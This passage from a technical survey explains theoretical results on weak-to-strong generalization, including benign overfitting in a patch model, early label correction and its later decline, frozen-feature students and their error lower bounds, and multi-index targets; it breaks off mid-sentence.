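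Below the threshold, the student's error is at least 0.12p_h, while the weak model's is about 0.5p_h. For p_h = 0.3, the student's error is at least 3.6% and the weak model's is about 15%. A student with an error of exactly 3.6% would close about 76% of the gap between the weak model and perfect accuracy. So the theorem proves that too little data prevents near-perfect accuracy, but it does not rule out the student outperforming the weak model.

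Kou and colleagues show how a constant of this size can arise in their own problem. When the random output from the noise is larger than the output from the signal, the student is wrong half the time, because the noise is unrelated to the label. They show that the noise output must be larger for at least one of the four noise vectors ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v, where v is a fixed and very short vector. Adding v barely changes the distribution of the noise, so the noise output is larger with nearly the same probability in all four cases, and that probability must be close to a quarter or higher. They obtain a lower bound of 0.22, and since the student is wrong in half of these cases, its error is at least 0.11.

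### What each condition is for

Oh and colleagues list six assumptions, (C1) to (C6), as Condition 3.1. Condition 3.2 adds that data are scarce. In the table, C is a sufficiently large constant, σ₀ is the standard deviation of the starting weights, and n_wk is the number of inputs used to train the weak model.

| Condition | What it requires | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| (C1) | d well above the squares of n_wk and n | Noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so memorizing one input hardly affects the others |
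| (C2) | n_wk and n at least of order 1/p² for the rarest kind of input, with probability p, and m at least of order log(n/δ) | Each kind of input occurs about as often as expected, and enough filters start on each side of every vector |
| (C3) | Very small σ₀ | What the student learns outweighs its random starting weights |
| (C4) | η ≤ 1/(Cσ_p²d^{3/2}) | Steps are too small to overshoot |
| (C5) | (2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖² ≥ Cp_b‖ν‖², and n_wk and n far above σ_p⁴d/((2p_e + p_b)²‖μ‖⁴) | Easy signals are easier to learn than hard ones, and both models learn them |
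| (C6) | p_b ≥ Cp_h and p_b‖ν‖² ≥ Cσ_p‖μ‖√(log T*) | Right labels far outnumber wrong ones for each hard vector, and the hard signal is not too weak |
| Condition 3.2 | n_wk and n at most σ_p²d/(C(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖² log T*) | Noise determines most of each training margin |

The first four are mainly technical. They let the proof replace random counts with their averages and ignore small interactions. (C1) also limits the amount of data, because the proof requires n√(log n/d) log T* to be small, which rules out a student trained on more than about √d inputs.

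(C5) describes the difference between the two kinds of signal. Its second part, the easy-signal version of requiring a large Q, makes the first exponential in the error bound vanish, so almost all remaining errors are on hard-only inputs.

Condition 3.2 provides the balance between right and wrong labels by limiting the signals' share of each margin. Up to constants, this share is n(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d) times the noise's share, which can grow to the order of log T*. The condition keeps this product below a small constant, so signals can make the margins of two inputs differ by only a small amount, even after very long training.

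(C6) contains two requirements. The first, p_b ≥ Cp_h, protects the student from wrong labels. If C had to be as large as 12¹⁶, the theorem would cover only weak models that almost never make a mistake. The second requirement ensures that some sample sizes are small enough to count as scarce data but still sufficient.

### Scarce data can still be enough

Condition 3.2 sets an upper limit on n, while benign overfitting requires Q ≥ C₂ and so sets a lower one:

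C₂σ_p⁴d/(p_b²‖ν‖⁴) ≤ n ≤ σ_p²d/(C(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖² log T*)

Both limits are proportional to d, so d cancels when we compare them. The upper limit is at least as large as the lower one if

p_b²‖ν‖⁴ ≥ CC₂(2p_e + p_b)σ_p²‖μ‖² log T*

Squaring the second part of (C6) gives p_b²‖ν‖⁴ ≥ C²σ_p²‖μ‖² log T*. Since 2p_e + p_b is at most 2, this is enough whenever C ≥ 2C₂. The upper limit is then at least C/(2C₂) times the lower one, so a larger C guarantees a wider range. Oh and colleagues mention in a footnote that (C6) makes the two requirements compatible.

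The range can be wide. Suppose all constants and logarithms are 1, and let d = 100 million, σ_p = 1, ‖μ‖ = 100, ‖ν‖ = 40, p_e = 0.3, p_b = 0.6 and p_h = 0.1. The noise vector is about 10,000 long, 250 times the length of a hard vector. The range then runs from about 109 to about 8,333 inputs. With 1,000 inputs, Q is about 9, so the student can learn the hard signal even though it fits its training labels almost entirely through noise.

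If ‖ν‖ is only 10, the lower limit rises to about 27,800 and the range is empty. Condition (C6) also fails, because p_b‖ν‖² = 60 is less than σ_p‖μ‖ = 100.

(C1) also limits the number of inputs to about √d, and (C6) alone does not ensure that the lower limit stays below this upper limit. That requires p_b²‖ν‖⁴ to exceed σ_p⁴√d by a sufficient factor, as it does in the first example (921,600 against 10,000).

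### Are both-signal inputs essential?

Theorem 3.4 proves that a large enough share of both-signal inputs is sufficient for weak-to-strong generalization when there is enough data. Oh and colleagues call such a share "essential", but the theorem does not establish this. It assumes (C6) in both the benign and harmful cases, so it does not cover a student with few both-signal inputs relative to hard-only ones. The failure it proves results from having too little data.

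The theorem implies, in a limited sense, that a large enough p_b is necessary. For a fixed n, lowering p_b lowers Q, and once Q falls below C₄, the error stays above 0.12p_h. This holds only while p_b satisfies (C6). A larger n can compensate for the lower p_b, as long as n still satisfies Condition 3.2.

The symmetry argument in the previous section shows that when p_b = 0, the student cannot succeed without information from another source. It does not imply that both-signal inputs must outnumber hard-only ones.

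The theorem doesn't cover shares between zero and Cp_h, but a simple calculation shows why learning becomes harder there. With p_h = 0.3 and p_b = 0.03, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones only if the average influence of a wrong label is less than 1.1 times that of a correct one, a much stricter limit than before.

Second, the wrong labels on hard-only inputs cancel only on average. If the weak model's guesses are independent coin tosses, the chance imbalance for one signed hard vector is typically about 0.87√(np_h), while the both-signal inputs contribute a surplus of np_b/4 right labels. The surplus exceeds the typical imbalance only when n is above about 4,000, but with p_b = 0.3, about 40 inputs are enough.

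Neither calculation gives a fixed minimum for p_b/p_h. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, a student still outperforms its weak model even though p_b equals p_h, which suggests that the proof requires a higher ratio than the effect does.

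## Correcting wrong labels early, and losing the correction later

With more inputs, the student learns the signals before it memorizes the noise. The table extends the earlier first-step comparison from 40 inputs to larger samples, again omitting the common factor.

| Inputs | Push toward an easy vector | Push toward a hard vector | Push toward one input's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 20 |
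| 2,000 | 176 | 18 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 1,760 | 184 | 20 |

Oh and colleagues have a separate theorem for this *data-abundant* case. It keeps (C1) to (C6) and replaces the scarcity condition with

n ≥ Cσ_p²d log T*/(p_b‖ν‖²)

which makes even the hard signal grow much faster than the memorized noise.

Even when data is "abundant", (C1) still limits n to about √d, so the new condition can be met only if the hard signal is strong. In the earlier example with d = 100 million and ‖ν‖ = 40, if all constants and logarithms were 1, the data would count as abundant from about 104,000 inputs, but √d is only 10,000. Hard vectors of length 200, with longer easy vectors to match, would lower the threshold to about 4,200.

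The smallest sample size in the abundant case is at least C³(log T*)² times the largest in the scarce case, and neither theorem covers the sizes in between.

### What the theorem guarantees

*Label correction* means that the student predicts the true label on training inputs whose pseudo-label is wrong. Theorem 3.6 assumes the same kind of weak model as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, there is then a step T_es, at most of order m/(η(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖²), at which two things hold:

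1. The student predicts the true label of every training input. It agrees with all the correct pseudo-labels and contradicts all the wrong ones.
2. Its error on new inputs satisfies the same upper bound as under benign overfitting, with a different constant.

Benign overfitting required assuming that Q is large, but here this follows from the other conditions. Substituting the minimum n into the definition of Q gives Q ≥ Cp_b‖ν‖² log T*/σ_p². Together, (C5) and (C6) imply p_b‖ν‖²/σ_p² ≥ ½C³ log T*, so Q ≥ ½C⁴(log T*)². The abundant case therefore has no harmful counterpart at step T_es.

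At that step the student agrees with only the correct pseudo-labels, which are about 85% of them when p_h = 0.3.

### How the signal outweighs a wrong label

On a mislabeled hard-only input, the learned signal again pushes the network's output toward the true class, while the memorized noise pushes it toward the wrong one. The signal's effect is roughly np_b‖ν‖²/(σ_p²d) times as large as the noise's. This ratio is small when data are scarce, and the new condition requires it to be at least C log T*.

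Stopping early keeps the wrong labels from gaining too much influence. Each early step raises a responding filter's inner product with μ_s by an amount of order η(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖²/m. After about T_es steps, the easy signal has raised the outputs to a moderate size that doesn't grow with n or d. The correctly labeled inputs still have a substantial share of their initial influence and outnumber the wrongly labeled ones, so they still determine the direction of training.

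### Why the correction may not last

Oh and colleagues attribute the later decline to the imbalance of influence between wrong and right pseudo-labels, which memorization prevents when data are scarce. As the student learns the hard signal better, each wrong label pulls more strongly against it. If the student's output on hard-only inputs has size z and favors the true class, an input with the wrong pseudo-label has e^z times the influence of one with the right pseudo-label. At z = 3, the two influences are about 0.95 and 0.05.

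The direction reverses when the wrong labels outweigh the right ones. If the both-signal inputs also have margin z, this happens roughly when e^z exceeds the earlier limit of 1 + p_b/p_h. That point is z = 0.69 when p_b = p_h and z = 2.4 when p_b = 10p_h. In practice the reversal could happen sooner, because both-signal inputs also contain an easy signal, which increases their margins and reduces their influence.

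Once the student fits the both-signal inputs well, further changes in its response to the hard signal come mainly from the hard-only inputs, about half of which have wrong labels. With labels split evenly, the logistic loss is lowest when the output is zero, so training reduces the student's response to the hard signal. This raises the loss on both-signal inputs only slightly, because the easy signal is enough to fit their labels. The calculation leaves out memorization, which gradually fits the wrong labels without using the hard signal and could halt the decline before the response to the hard signal is gone.

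Oh and colleagues observed the decline in experiments but did not prove it. The student's accuracy often fell after this early phase, then leveled off near or below the weak model's accuracy. Theorem 3.6 describes the student only at one early step.

### A related result for random label errors

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves both an early correction of wrong labels and a later decline for the one-signal problem that Kou and colleagues studied, with the labels of each class flipped at a fixed rate. Han and colleagues assume that n‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d) is of constant order, so signal learning and memorization proceed at similar rates. This corresponds to the intermediate amount of data that Oh and colleagues' theorems do not cover.

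In the first stage, the network learns the signal slightly faster than the noise. By the end of this stage, it fits every correctly labeled input and predicts the true class of every mislabeled one, and its test error is close to zero. In the second stage, the training loss converges and the network fits a constant fraction of the wrong labels using the noise in those inputs. The test error is then at least half the smaller of the two flipping rates, so it is at least 10% if both rates are 20%.

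This lower bound depends on an unusual test distribution. Han and colleagues build each test input's noise patch by adding fresh noise to the noise of a random training input. This represents misleading features that recur in real data, such as image backgrounds. If the training input had a wrong label, the network's memorization of it pushes the test prediction toward the wrong class. The bound therefore doesn't show that accuracy falls on inputs with entirely new noise, such as those in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

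Han and colleagues show that the learned signal can shrink but never disappears. As it shrinks, the mislabeled inputs lose some of their extra influence, and the signal can grow again. In the patch model, however, the easy signal alone can fit the labels of inputs that contain both signals, so less prevents the network from forgetting the hard signal.

Han and colleagues found the same two stages in an image network trained on CIFAR-10 airplanes and automobiles with 20% of the labels flipped. The network's agreement with the flipped labels first dropped, then rose to 100%. Their theory covers only random flips, but a weak model's mistakes depend on the input.

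### Three sample sizes in simulation

Oh and colleagues trained the student with the simulation settings from the earlier examples (d = 2,000, ‖μ‖ = 0.4, ‖ν‖ = 0.35, σ_p = 0.1, p_e = 0.4 and p_h = p_b = 0.3). The student had m = 50 filters, and its starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. They used stochastic gradient descent, with a random batch of 256 inputs at each step and η = 0.1. Training lasted 2,000 passes through the data for the two smaller samples and 10,000 for the largest. The labels came from the weak model with 85.1% accuracy.

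The values of Q below are arithmetic from these settings.

| Inputs | Q | Accuracy on the pseudo-labels | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Reaches 100% | Stays close to the weak model's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Rises first | Rises later and ends above the weak model's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Stays near the weak model's accuracy at first, then rises | Becomes nearly perfect early, then falls |

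The first run looks like harmful overfitting, the second looks like benign overfitting, and the third shows early label correction followed by a decline. The student with the highest Q lost much of what it had learned, so when data are abundant, a large Q does not ensure a good result at the end of training.

None of the three runs satisfies the conditions of the theorems. The following checks are also arithmetic:

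- (C1) fails for the student as well as for the weak model. Even the smallest student sample is too large, since 75² = 5,625 and d is 2,000.
- Both parts of (C6) fail. The first fails because p_b equals p_h, and the second because p_b‖ν‖² is 0.037 and σ_p‖μ‖ is 0.040.
- The limit for scarce data is 114/(C log T*) inputs. The smallest run took 2,000 steps, so log T* is at least 7.6 and the limit is at most 15 inputs for C = 1. Both the 75-input and 2,000-input runs exceed it.
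- Abundance begins at 544C log T* inputs. The largest run took almost 800,000 steps, so this is at least about 7,400 for C = 1. The largest sample passes this one test if C is small, while 2,000 inputs fall in the gap between the two cases.

The runs show the three behaviors outside the theory's stated conditions, which suggests that the behaviors are more general than the proofs. But three sample sizes are too few to locate the transitions between them or to test how the thresholds scale with d.

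Because the experiment is outside the conditions, there is also another possible explanation for the decline at 20,000 inputs. When two hard patches cancel, the weak model's label is the sign of w · ξ, so it depends on a fixed direction in the noise rather than on chance. A student with fewer than √d inputs cannot recover this direction, but one with ten times as many inputs as coordinates may be able to. Multiplying the noise patch of each of the sample's roughly 6,000 hard-only inputs by its pseudo-label and averaging the results would give a direction whose alignment with the weak model's is up to about 0.8.

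A student that learned this direction would copy the weak model's guesses on new inputs. A student could instead forget the hard signal because individual labels are wrong. Training a second student on the same inputs, but with labels drawn at random for the hard-only inputs, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Bright and dark digits

Oh and colleagues also tested larger networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They left the digits 0 to 3 unchanged and multiplied the pixels of the digits 4 to 9 by 0.02, which made them almost invisible. They then replaced a five-pixel border around each image with Gaussian noise and placed two images side by side, with both digits even or both odd. The networks had to classify each pair as even or odd.

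A pair of bright digits serves as an easy-only input, a pair of dark digits as a hard-only input, and a mixed pair as an input with both signals. If all digits are equally common and pairs are random, about 16% of inputs are easy-only, 36% are hard-only and 48% contain both signals.

The weak model had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and was trained on 500 pairs with true labels. The student had three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 512 neurons. Each model trained for 300 passes with the Adam optimizer, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. The table gives mean test accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations in parentheses. The gains are differences between the means.

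| Pseudo-labeled inputs | Weak model | Student | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% (0.45) | 84.62% (3.95) | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% (0.13) | 88.34% (1.28) | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% (1.50) | 88.46% (2.85) | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% (0.52) | 87.44% (2.73) | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% (1.39) | 86.55% (1.22) | +0.69 |

The gain rises and then falls, as Oh and colleagues expected from their theory. But the largest gain is only about 2.4 points, and the students' accuracies have standard deviations of up to about 4. If we treat the runs as independent, the gain at 1,000 inputs is about four times its standard error, which is fairly clear evidence that the student outperforms the weak model there. The other four differences are less than 1.5 times their standard errors. The drop in the gain from 1,000 to 2,500 inputs is about 1.7 times its standard error, so the decline could be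 chance. Comparing each student with its own weak model might give a more precise result, but that would require more than the published means and deviations.

The weak model also differs from the one in the theory because it can partly detect the hard signal. If it only guessed on pairs of dark digits, its accuracy would be at most about 82%. Its accuracy is 86%, so it must label at least 61% of those pairs correctly. The table contains only final accuracies, so it cannot show whether the students trained on more inputs were better earlier in training.

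A gain that rises and falls with the number of pseudo-labels can also have a simpler cause. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a linear student that has the same form as its weak model and trains until it fits its pseudo-labels exactly. When there are fewer inputs than coordinates, the student can reproduce only part of the weak model. It outperforms the weak model if that part contains enough of the weak model's signal and little of its error. When there are at least as many inputs as coordinates, the student copies the weak model exactly, so the gain is zero.

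In one of their simulations with 400 coordinates, the student began to outperform the weak model at about 38 pseudo-labels. The MNIST results are compatible with both this mechanism and the account by Oh and colleagues, since each predicts that too many pseudo-labels can reduce the gain.

### Stopping without true labels

Theorem 3.6 shows that a good stopping time exists but does not give a practical way to find it. The expression for T_es contains an unspecified constant and the length and frequency of the easy signal, which are unknown for real data. Han and colleagues face the same problem and suggest using accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labeled inputs kept out of training.

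In the patch model, a small validation set with true labels would be enough to detect the student's later decline. Of 100 random inputs, about 30 would contain only the hard signal, and the student's accuracy on these would be near 100% at the best time and near 50% if it had lost the hard signal. But weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where people cannot reliably label the hard inputs. If the validation set contained only inputs with an easy signal, the student's accuracy on it could stay near 100% throughout training and hide the decline.

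Validating against pseudo-labels does not solve this. Suppose the weak model guesses on hard-only inputs, independently of the hard signal. A student that classifies all of these inputs correctly agrees with the weak model on half of them, and so does a student that has lost the hard signal and makes its own unrelated guesses. With the simulation's proportions, both students agree with the weak model on about 85% of new inputs. A student that copied the weak model's guesses would agree more often than either, so stopping when agreement is highest could mean stopping at the worst time.

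The difference between agreement on training inputs and agreement on new inputs is more informative. Both are about 85% at T_es. When the student starts to fit wrong labels, agreement on training inputs rises toward 100%, while agreement on new inputs may not rise. Stopping when this gap opens would have kept most of the gain in the run with 20,000 inputs, but it would have ended training too early in the run with 2,000, because that student fitted its pseudo-labels before its accuracy on new inputs had finished rising. Using this rule therefore requires knowing which case applies, and Oh and colleagues did not test it.

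A practitioner who knew the right moment to stop training could also remove or correct the wrong labels then. Han and colleagues prove that, at the end of their first stage, every correctly labeled input has a loss of at most log 2 and every mislabeled one a loss of at least log 2. Removing the inputs with a loss above log 2 would remove exactly the wrong labels. Theorem 3.6 implies the same separation for a weak model's mistakes, because the logistic loss exceeds log 2 whenever the student contradicts a label. Replacing the pseudo-labels with the student's own predictions would also give a fully correct training set. Burns and colleagues use a related method, an additional loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. Oh and colleagues propose analyzing this method but have not done so.

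Results in other recent analyses also depend on when training stops. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)* (Geng, Hansen and Li, 2026) shows that logistic training can produce a gain if it stops after a finite time. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study students with frozen random features. They find that the best stopping time depends on the target and that different parts of one target can require incompatible times.

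Limiting the number of pseudo-labels is an alternative to stopping early. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, a student trained to the end on 2,000 inputs still outperformed the weak model, while a student trained on 20,000 lost its early advantage. Zeinalpour and Najafi also point to *Distillation Scaling Laws* by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found that too many labels from a weaker language model eventually removed the student's gain. But the useful range of sample sizes depends on the noise and the structure of the inputs, so choosing a size without true labels is as difficult as choosing when to stop.

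## Does the gain depend on the features moving?

A student's accuracy can also rise and then fall during training when its hidden layer is fixed. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, show that such a student can outperform its weak model by a wide margin, so a gain does not always require feature learning. But feature learning might still be necessary for the kind of gain Oh and colleagues find, where the student becomes almost perfect while its weak model still does no better than chance on some inputs.

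### A wide student with frozen features

Both of Medvedev and colleagues' models are two-layer networks. Their first-layer weights are random draws from the same distribution, and training changes only the output weights. The weak model has M neurons. The student has far more, and the proofs treat it as infinitely wide.

The weak model learns from unlimited true labels and reaches the lowest error that its M features allow, so all its remaining error comes from having too few neurons. The student starts with output weights of zero and trains on unlimited inputs, using the weak model's numerical outputs rather than their signs as pseudo-labels. Error is the average squared difference from the truth, scaled so that always outputting zero gives an error of 1. L denotes the weak model's error.

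The student's training has an exact solution. Its frozen features determine a set of functions e₁, e₂, … that are uncorrelated over the input distribution, each with its own learning speed λ_k. After training for a time t, the student computes

f_t(x) = the sum over k of (1 − exp(−λ_k t)) c_k e_k(x)

where c_k is the weak model's component along e_k. The student thus copies every component of the weak model, some faster than others. If the target consists of fast components and the weak model's error mostly of slow ones, stopping in between keeps the target and leaves out most of the error.

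For example, with speeds of 1 and 0.01, the student has copied 99.3% of the fast component and 4.9% of the slow one at t = 5. By t = 500, it has copied 99.3% of the slow component too. With unlimited training it reproduces the weak model exactly, so early stopping is essential in this setting.

The linear version of the model shows why the weak model's error is mostly in slow components. In this version, each input coordinate's learning speed is its variance, and the target depends only on a few high-variance coordinates. Each random neuron of the weak model responds to all coordinates. With few neurons, the weak model cannot cancel the unwanted responses, so its output contains a little of every low-variance coordinate, and the student learns these coordinates last.

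### How much smaller the student's error can be

For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the target is a polynomial of even degree k with only even terms, plus possibly a linear function. If M is at least of order d^{2k}, the student's error is at most of order L/√M, up to logarithmic factors, so the ratio of the student's error to the weak model's goes to zero as M grows.

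Expressing this as a power of L requires knowing how small L can be for a given M. Medvedev and colleagues assume Gaussian universality, meaning that the average error would stay the same if Gaussian variables replaced the functions e_k. Experiments support this assumption in several settings, but it has not been proved for this network. If it holds, L is at least of order M^{−1.02} when d exceeds 200. So 1/√M is at most of order L^{0.49}, and the student's error is at most of order L^{1.49}.

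For linear networks they prove a stronger result without this assumption. If the target depends on a fixed number of coordinates with variance 1, and the other coordinates have much smaller variance, the student's error is at most of order L², up to logarithmic factors. In this theorem, the weak model's error L goes to zero as the networks grow. In a variant where L stays away from zero, the student's error is at most 100L². That bound guarantees a gain only if L is below 0.01, but in simulations of the linear network the student's error was close to L² itself.

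### Why the student's error cannot vanish on its own

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that L² is the best possible rate. A short calculation shows where it comes from. Scale the target so that its average square is 1. The weak model minimizes squared error over its features, so its output is the target's projection onto the functions those features can express. This projection equals (1 − L) times the target plus a part that is uncorrelated with the target and has an average square of L(1 − L). The weak model's error is then

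L² + L(1 − L) = L

where L² comes from understating the target and L(1 − L) from the uncorrelated part. A student can discard the uncorrelated part, but its labels contain the target at only 1 − L of its true size. If it learns exactly that much, its error is L².

A student whose features do not separate the two parts cleanly can do slightly better. The theorem of Medvedev and colleagues covers this case as well:

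student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²/4 ≥ ¾L²

The values below follow from this formula.

| Weak model's error L | Student's error is at least |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The student's error can approach zero only if the weak model's does, and a weak model that has learned almost nothing cannot produce a good student. The bound still allows a student to recover much of the performance gap, up to 91% of the distance to zero error at L = 0.1. Training a chain of students, each on the previous one's outputs, does not remove the limit, since every student's error is at least ¼L².

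The theorem's main premise is that neither model could lower its own training error by scaling its output toward zero. Gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) satisfies this for any fixed features and any stopping time, if the output weights start at zero. This includes features from pre-training, so the bound still holds with better frozen features. The bound need not hold if the student starts from pre-trained *output* weights, because it may then already contain more of the target than its labels do. The premise uses averages over the whole input distribution, so it describes training on unlimited data.

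### Comparing this limit with the patch model

In the patch model, the student's error can become very small while the weak model's stays near p_h/2. This result and the frozen-feature result measure different things, so comparing them does not show that a frozen-feature student could not do the same.

Even where the lower bound applies, it does not rule out perfect classification. It limits squared error, which penalizes an output of the wrong size even if its sign is right, while the patch results measure only whether the sign is wrong. With the earlier proportions (p_e = 0.4, p_h = p_b = 0.3), a linear weak model that minimizes squared error has error L ≈ 0.36, and the bound for a frozen-feature student is about 0.10. A student that always outputs 0.6 times the true label satisfies the theorem's premise and classifies every input correctly, although its squared error is 0.16.

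The pseudo-labels differ too. Oh and colleagues use only the sign of the weak model's output, which removes the understatement that causes the L² term. Labels of ±1 that are sometimes wrong also violate the premise, because scaling them down would reduce their squared error. The patch student also trains on a finite sample with the logistic loss. The weak models fail for different reasons, since one has too few random neurons and the other is linear, so it cannot detect a signal that can appear with either sign.

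Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that an even sharper contrast between student and weak model can arise without feature learning. Both models are linear classifiers on frozen Gaussian features, trained until they fit their labels exactly. The true label depends on one direction, which stands out more in the student's features than in the weak model's. The weak model trains on n true labels and the student on many more pseudo-labels. As n grows, the weak model's classification error can approach ½ while the student's approaches zero.

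This works because the pseudo-labels are correct slightly more than half the time. With enough of them, the surplus of correct labels outweighs the noise in the student's output. The student's accuracy is ½ + arctan(s)/π, where s is the ratio of the true signal to everything else in its output, so s = 1 gives 75% and s = 10 gives about 97%. If the number of pseudo-labels grows too slowly with n, the student's accuracy also stays near chance. The student's advantage comes from its initial features, which stay fixed during training. Nearly perfect accuracy in a student trained by a poor weak model is therefore not evidence of feature learning.

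### Could a frozen student learn the hard signal?

Wu and Sahai's data differ from the patch data, where the hard vectors appear with either sign. But a wide enough frozen layer can handle these too. Suppose the filters w_r have random Gaussian entries, and give each one the output weight

a_r = |w_r · μ₁| − |w_r · μ₋₁| + |w_r · ν₁| − |w_r · ν₋₁|

A filter that responds strongly to ν₁ or −ν₁ tends to have a large |w_r · ν₁|, which gives it a larger output weight. Averaged over infinitely many filters, the output is positive for the patches μ₁, ν₁ and −ν₁, negative for μ₋₁, ν₋₁ and −ν₋₁, and zero for noise, so the network classifies every input correctly.

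With finitely many filters, the responses to noise do not cancel completely. For the vector lengths in Oh and colleagues' simulation, a frozen student with these output weights needs about 10,000 filters to reduce the error on hard-only inputs to around 0.1%. Their student with moving filters had 50. A frozen student with 50 filters might therefore fail where theirs succeeds, but that would show only that 50 frozen filters are too few, not that frozen features fail in general.

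This calculation shows that good output weights exist, but not that training on pseudo-labels would find them, since choosing them this way requires knowing the signals. Training might still find similar weights, because inputs with both signals give a student with frozen features the same surplus of correct labels for each hard vector as a student with moving features.

A student whose filters move also depends on its random starting weights, which decide whether a filter learns ν_s or −ν_s. Moving the filters still helps, because adding a multiple of ν_s to a filter changes its response to that signal without changing its response to noise. Raising the filter's output weight amplifies both responses, so a student with frozen filters has to rely on many filters whose noise responses cancel.

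Theorists have proved that learned features have an advantage on some other problems. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) cites such results for sparse parities, where the label depends on whether an even or odd number of a few hidden coordinates are negative, and for targets that depend on the input only through one or a few directions. No published theorem appears to show that a frozen-feature student must fail on the patch data, or that it needs more pseudo-labels than one with moving features, although the patch model suggests such a separation.

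### A gain without early stopping or a stronger student

The frozen student of Medvedev and colleagues needs early stopping, and Wu and Sahai's student needs better features than its weak model has. Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear student has neither, but can still improve simply because it has fewer pseudo-labels than input coordinates.

If the student starts from zero and trains to convergence on m pseudo-labeled inputs, its weight vector becomes the projection of the weak model's weight vector onto the m-dimensional space that the inputs span. On average, the projection keeps more of the weight vector's components in directions where the inputs vary strongly, so the student benefits if the weak model's error lies mainly in directions where the inputs vary little.

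The range of pseudo-label counts that produce a gain depends on how quickly the variances fall, and it need not be narrow. Zeinalpour and Najafi let the i-th variance be i^{−α} and let both the number of pseudo-labels m and the number of coordinates p grow. If α is above 1 and at most 2, the student improves for every fixed ratio m/p below 1. If α is between 2 and 1 + √2, it improves only when m/p exceeds a critical value.

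The student's advantage can also disappear and return as the number of pseudo-labels grows. In a simulation with 400 coordinates, noisy true labels and α = 2.2, the student outperformed the weak model with one or two pseudo-labels, did worse with 3 to 29, and outperformed it again with about 30 or more.

Zeinalpour and Najafi also took the linear random-feature model of Medvedev and colleagues and trained the student to convergence on a limited number of pseudo-labels. The student could still improve, but only if it had more features than the weak model. So even in that model, a limited supply of pseudo-labels can replace early stopping.

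### What an observed gain says about the mechanism

The size of a student's gain over its weak model does not show what caused the gain. A later decline does not identify the cause either, because students with frozen features also lose their gain when they train too long or on too many pseudo-labels.

A more informative experiment would be to train two students from the same starting weights on the same pseudo-labels, with the hidden layer of one frozen. Burns and colleagues made this kind of comparison between probing and fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did better. In the patch model, researchers could also vary the number of filters and measure accuracy on hard-only inputs separately. If the frozen student matched the other student's accuracy once it was wide enough, feature learning would mainly reduce the number of neurons needed. If it still needed many more pseudo-labels at every width,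 feature learning would reduce the amount of data needed.

Such an experiment could show a difference between two training procedures, but proving a separation would require a lower bound on the error of every student that trains only its output weights on the patch data, at a sample size where the student with moving features succeeds.

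## Combining a direction taught by the weak model with one known from pre-training

In the patch model, the pseudo-labels contain some information about the hard signal, and a student with enough inputs can extract it. But in a setting where the true answer is a sum of two components and the weak model has learned only one, its labels contain almost no information about the other.

Moniri and Hassani study a student that already has the component the weak model lacks from pre-training and needs to learn only the other from the weak model. Their example is holding a coherent conversation in an unfamiliar language. This requires logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but carries over between tasks, and vocabulary and grammar, which are simple but specific to the language. A small model trained on the language may pick up its vocabulary and grammar without learning to reason. A large model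 that learned to reason from other material could then learn the language from the small model's outputs.

### Targets that depend on one or two directions

In their model, each skill is a direction in the input space. The input x consists of d independent standard normal numbers. A *single-index model* is a target that depends on x only through one direction β, so that y = g(x · β). The function g is the *link function*. A *multi-index model* depends on x through a few directions. Moniri and Hassani use two:

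y = σ_e(x · β_e) + σ_h(x · β_h)

The easy direction β_e and the hard direction β_h are perpendicular unit vectors. The label y is a number here, not a class.

The shape of the link function determines how hard a direction is to learn. To describe this shape, theorists write the function as a sum of *Hermite polynomials*, which begin with

H₁(z) = z, H₂(z) = z² − 1, H₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

If z is a standard normal variable, the average of H_j(z)H_k(z) is zero whenever j and k differ, so the terms in a link function's Hermite expansion are uncorrelated. The *information exponent* of the link function is the lowest positive degree with a nonzero coefficient in this expansion.

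| Link function | Hermite expansion | Information exponent |
|---|---|---|
| z | H₁ | 1 |
| z³ | 3H₁ + H₃ | 1 |
| z² − 1 | H₂ | 2 |
| \|z\| | a constant, then H₂ and higher even degrees | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | H₃ | 3 |

The exponent is 1 exactly when the average of z g(z) is not zero, meaning a straight line can predict part of the output. For z² − 1, the average is zero because z and −z give the same output. For z³ − 3z, it is zero because z(z³ − 3z) is negative for small |z| and positive for large |z|, and the two parts cancel. The absolute value that a student needs for the hard vectors in the patch model also has information exponent 2.

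Moniri and Hassani assume that σ_e has information exponent 1 and that σ_h has a higher one.

### One gradient step for each network

Both models are two-layer networks with an activation σ of information exponent 1. Their output weights a_r stay fixed and form a vector whose length does not grow with d. The weak model's first-layer weights start at random with variance 1/d per entry, so each weight vector initially has length about 1 and alignment about 1/√d with any given direction.

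The weak model trains on n true labels with the *correlation loss*,

−(1/n) × the sum over i of y_i f(x_i),

which falls when the outputs vary together with the labels. One gradient step of size η changes each neuron by

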